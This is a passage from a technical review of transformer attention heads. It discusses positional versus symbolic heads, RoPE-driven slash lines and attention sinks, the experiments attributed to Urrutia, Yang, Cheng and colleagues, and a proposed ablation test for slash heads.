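A head can be positional without being a slash head. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two kinds of puzzle. In the number puzzle, the model starts at the last token and moves back by the number it finds there, repeating this for up to four moves until it reaches a letter. For example, if the last token is 2, the model moves back two positions, and if it finds a 6 there, it moves back six more. In the letter puzzle, the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the pair to visit next.

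Both scores started high because attention in an untrained model is nearly even. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, each head was clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The model used both kinds for the number puzzle and only symbolic heads for the letter puzzle. It learned one-move number puzzles first and those with more moves later, as more positional heads formed. It learned letter puzzles of all lengths at about the same time, when the symbolic head in the last layer formed.

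In the number puzzle, the attending token determines the lag. Urrutia and colleagues show how one rotating pair can do this. All keys point in the same direction, and the query for each number starts that many steps behind, so RoPE aligns it with the key at the right position. The queries and keys in layer 1 of the trained model are arranged similarly.

Such a head could miss Cheng's threshold even if it worked perfectly. With 20 equally common numbers, its average slash score would be 0.05 at each of the 20 lags. Slash heads are a narrower group than positional heads because their preferred lag must be the same for most attending tokens.

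The number puzzle also becomes harder as the text gets longer. If one rotating pair has to distinguish n positions around a circle, some neighbouring positions differ by an angle of at most $2\pi/n$. For vectors of length 1, the gap between the best and second-best logit is then at most about

$$1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\approx\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}.$$

This is 0.077 for 16 positions and 0.002 for 100. Matching letters doesn't require separate angles for different positions, so a pair that hardly rotates can keep the gap large. The model trained on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length. The model trained on the number puzzle hardly worked beyond the original length.

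This limit may not apply to slash heads. A head with many rotating pairs and one fixed lag doesn't need a single pair to give every position its own angle. In Singh's experiments, RoPE heads kept their peak at the right lag on longer sequences.

Urrutia and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on puzzles with one move, with reasoning turned off. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number version and above 65% on the letter version. These results agree with the theory, but the test measured only the answers, so it doesn't show which heads produced them.

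### Sinks and slashes from slowly changing queries

Yang and colleagues treat a text as a time series and derive both vertical and slash lines from the assumption that each query differs only slightly from the one before it. Whether a head produces a vertical or a slash line depends on the keys and on RoPE.

In a vertical line, successive queries attend to the same key. The lag grows by one with each query, so each rotating pair turns one step further. If a slow pair dominates the logit, this step barely changes it, so a key with a high logit for one query also has a high logit for the next. This produces the re-access pattern.

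For a slash line, move both the attending and the attended token forward by one. The lag and the rotation stay the same, so

$$s_{i+1,j+1}-s_{i,j}=(q_{i+1}-q_i)^\top R^{-\Delta}k_{j+1}+q_i^\top R^{-\Delta}(k_{j+1}-k_j),$$

leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the keys also change slowly, both terms are small. The logit then stays almost the same along the slash line, which produces the sequential pattern.

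These results explain why a line continues but not why it is brighter than its surroundings, since they also hold for perfectly even attention. When the conditions for both patterns hold, the logits change little down the columns and along the diagonals. They then also change little along the rows, so there can be no sharp line. A sharp vertical line therefore needs a key that differs from its neighbours, and a sharp slash line needs rotations fast enough to separate neighbouring lags.

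Yang and colleagues support the account with measurements of two models. The average query similarity was about 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. In one head with a vertical line, a single slow pair supplied about 51% of the total weight of all pairs at the sink.

They also altered one slash head whose successive queries had a similarity of 0.99. When they removed RoPE, its diagonal broke into segments and vertical streaks appeared. When they kept RoPE but shuffled some queries, similarity fell to 0.97 and scattered bright spots appeared around the diagonal. This is direct evidence that both the queries and the rotations matter, but it comes from one head on one text, and the changes were judged by eye.

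The claim that predictable patterns require similar successive queries is less well supported. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the logits must change when the query changes. But if successive queries have the same length, the constants in their proof keep the bound from ever being above zero. The number puzzle is a counterexample to the claim, because its queries differ from one number to the next while attention follows a simple rule.

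Yang's condition of slow change is also weaker than the near-constancy that Cheng and colleagues measured. Small differences between neighbouring queries can add up over thousands of tokens, so a head could gradually change its preferred lag and still meet the condition at every step.

The temporal account also predicts the distance between repeated slash lines. If one rotating pair with frequency $g$ dominates the logit, the lines should be $2\pi/g$ tokens apart. Yang and colleagues tested this by moving the largest values in a Qwen2.5 head's keys to faster-rotating pairs. New parallel lines appeared, further apart for the slower of the two pairs tested. The formula gives distances of about 10 and 18 tokens for these pairs.

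However, the largest pair does not necessarily determine the pattern. In the unaltered head, this pair takes more than two million tokens to complete a rotation, so over short distances it adds almost the same amount to every logit. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, so other pairs or differences in content must have produced that head's single diagonal.

### How sinks differ from slash heads

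Together, these results suggest that nearly constant queries can produce either a sink or a slash line, depending on the keys. This comparison is an inference from the RoPE formula and the experiments above. If every query is $q$, the logit is

$$s_{ij}=q^\top R^{-\Delta}k_j .$$

| Queries | Keys | Pairs that determine the logit | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | One stands out and matches the query | Slow | Sink |
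| Nearly constant | Nearly identical before rotation | Fast enough to separate lags | Slash line |
| Different for each attending token | Nearly identical before rotation | Fast enough to separate lags | Positional, with a changing lag |
| Nearly constant | Many different directions | Slow | Vertical lines at matching tokens |

When Yang and colleagues removed RoPE from a slash head, vertical streaks appeared, which fits this comparison. Without rotation, the logits can no longer depend directly on the lag, so small differences between keys become more visible. But a broken diagonal remained, so this head also favoured nearby tokens for reasons other than RoPE.

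Nearly constant queries therefore don't distinguish slash heads from sinks, and one head can show both patterns. But nearly constant queries, nearly identical keys and suitable rotations together define a recognisable mechanism, so there is a reasonable case for treating RoPE slash heads as a family. This family would exclude previous-token heads that use other positional encodings and diagonal heads that rely on content, although both can have high slash scores.

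### Fixed lines and lines that move

Cheng's slash lines mostly persist on random tokens, whereas MInference and similar methods select new slash lines for each prompt. Both can be true because a slash line can come from the part of a head's queries and keys that is shared across tokens, or from repeated text, as in an induction head.

Yang and colleagues' seasonal pattern also comes from repetition in the text. If the queries and keys repeat every L tokens, as they might in a table with rows of equal length, the attention pattern can repeat at the same interval. According to their theorem, this happens when the dominant rotating pair makes close to a whole number of turns in L tokens. The text determines L, so longer table rows would put the lines in the attention pattern further apart. The proof treats the other rotating pairs as negligible, but they could disrupt the pattern even if the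 text repeated exactly.

The methods also favour different lines. Cheng and colleagues chose heads by their average score over many prompts, which favours fixed lines. This is partly why the heads they chose keep their pattern on random tokens. MInference uses a single prompt, so it can pick up both fixed and moving lines.

Prompts that repeat a block of random tokens could distinguish a slash head's line from an induction head's. If the block had 100 tokens in some prompts and 150 in others, the slash head's line would stay at the same lag, while the induction head's would move from lag 99 to lag 149.

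### Function

Attending at a fixed lag doesn't give slash heads a common function. A diagonal head brings in no information from other positions, while a previous-token head can provide input to an induction circuit. Cheng and colleagues describe slash heads at other lags as passing information directly from the token Δ positions back. The attention pattern makes this possible, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

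Urrutia and colleagues (2025) found a clearer functional division between positional and symbolic heads in experiments with one-layer models. In one task, the last token gives a position and the model must return the symbol there. They prove that a positional head with one rotating pair can solve this task but a purely symbolic head cannot. In another task, the model must find the earlier copy of a symbol and return the number attached to it. A symbolic head works for this task, but a simple positional head does not.

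The rotation speed affected what the trained models could learn. The position task needed a pair that rotated fast enough to separate neighbouring positions but slowly enough not to complete a full turn within the text. The models did best on the symbol task with slow rotations. When the pair rotated too slowly for the position task, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the text.

Some tasks need both kinds of behaviour. To return the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, the head has to match the symbol and prefer its most recent copy. Urrutia and colleagues prove that one head can do this with two pairs, one that doesn't rotate and one that rotates slowly enough.

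These tasks separate fetching by position from fetching by content, but not slash heads from other positional heads, because the lag required in the position task changes with the last token. Slash heads are therefore better described, by function, as a subset of positional heads, with previous-token heads as the best-understood example.

### Response to intervention

Altering different slash heads also has different effects, even when the heads have the same lag. In Li's experiment with the sine terms, induction in each RoPE model depended clearly on one strong previous-token head and hardly at all on others. Other heads could be compensating for the altered ones, so these previous-token heads may still work in the same way.

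Cheng and colleagues' frequency experiment measured slash scores but not the quality of the models' predictions, so it tests the cause of slash lines but not their use. The WavePrune tests did measure task performance, but they changed all heads at once.

Yang and colleagues removed whole layers, preferring those with similar successive queries because they expected these layers to add less new information. With nine of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers removed, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 59.1%, compared with 53.5% for ShortGPT, a pruning method that doesn't use query similarity. But the two methods removed eight of the same layers and differed only in whether the ninth was layer 20 or 21, so the result is weak evidence about slash heads in general.

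A more direct test would be to select heads that each have one slash line, at lag 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all the lines equally strong, and block each head's attention at the lag of its line. Researchers could measure the loss on ordinary text and on tasks that require the token exactly that many positions back. As a control, they could block the same amount of attention at other lags. If performance fell mainly on the task that matched the blocked lag, this would show that the head uses its slash line to retrieve information from that distance.
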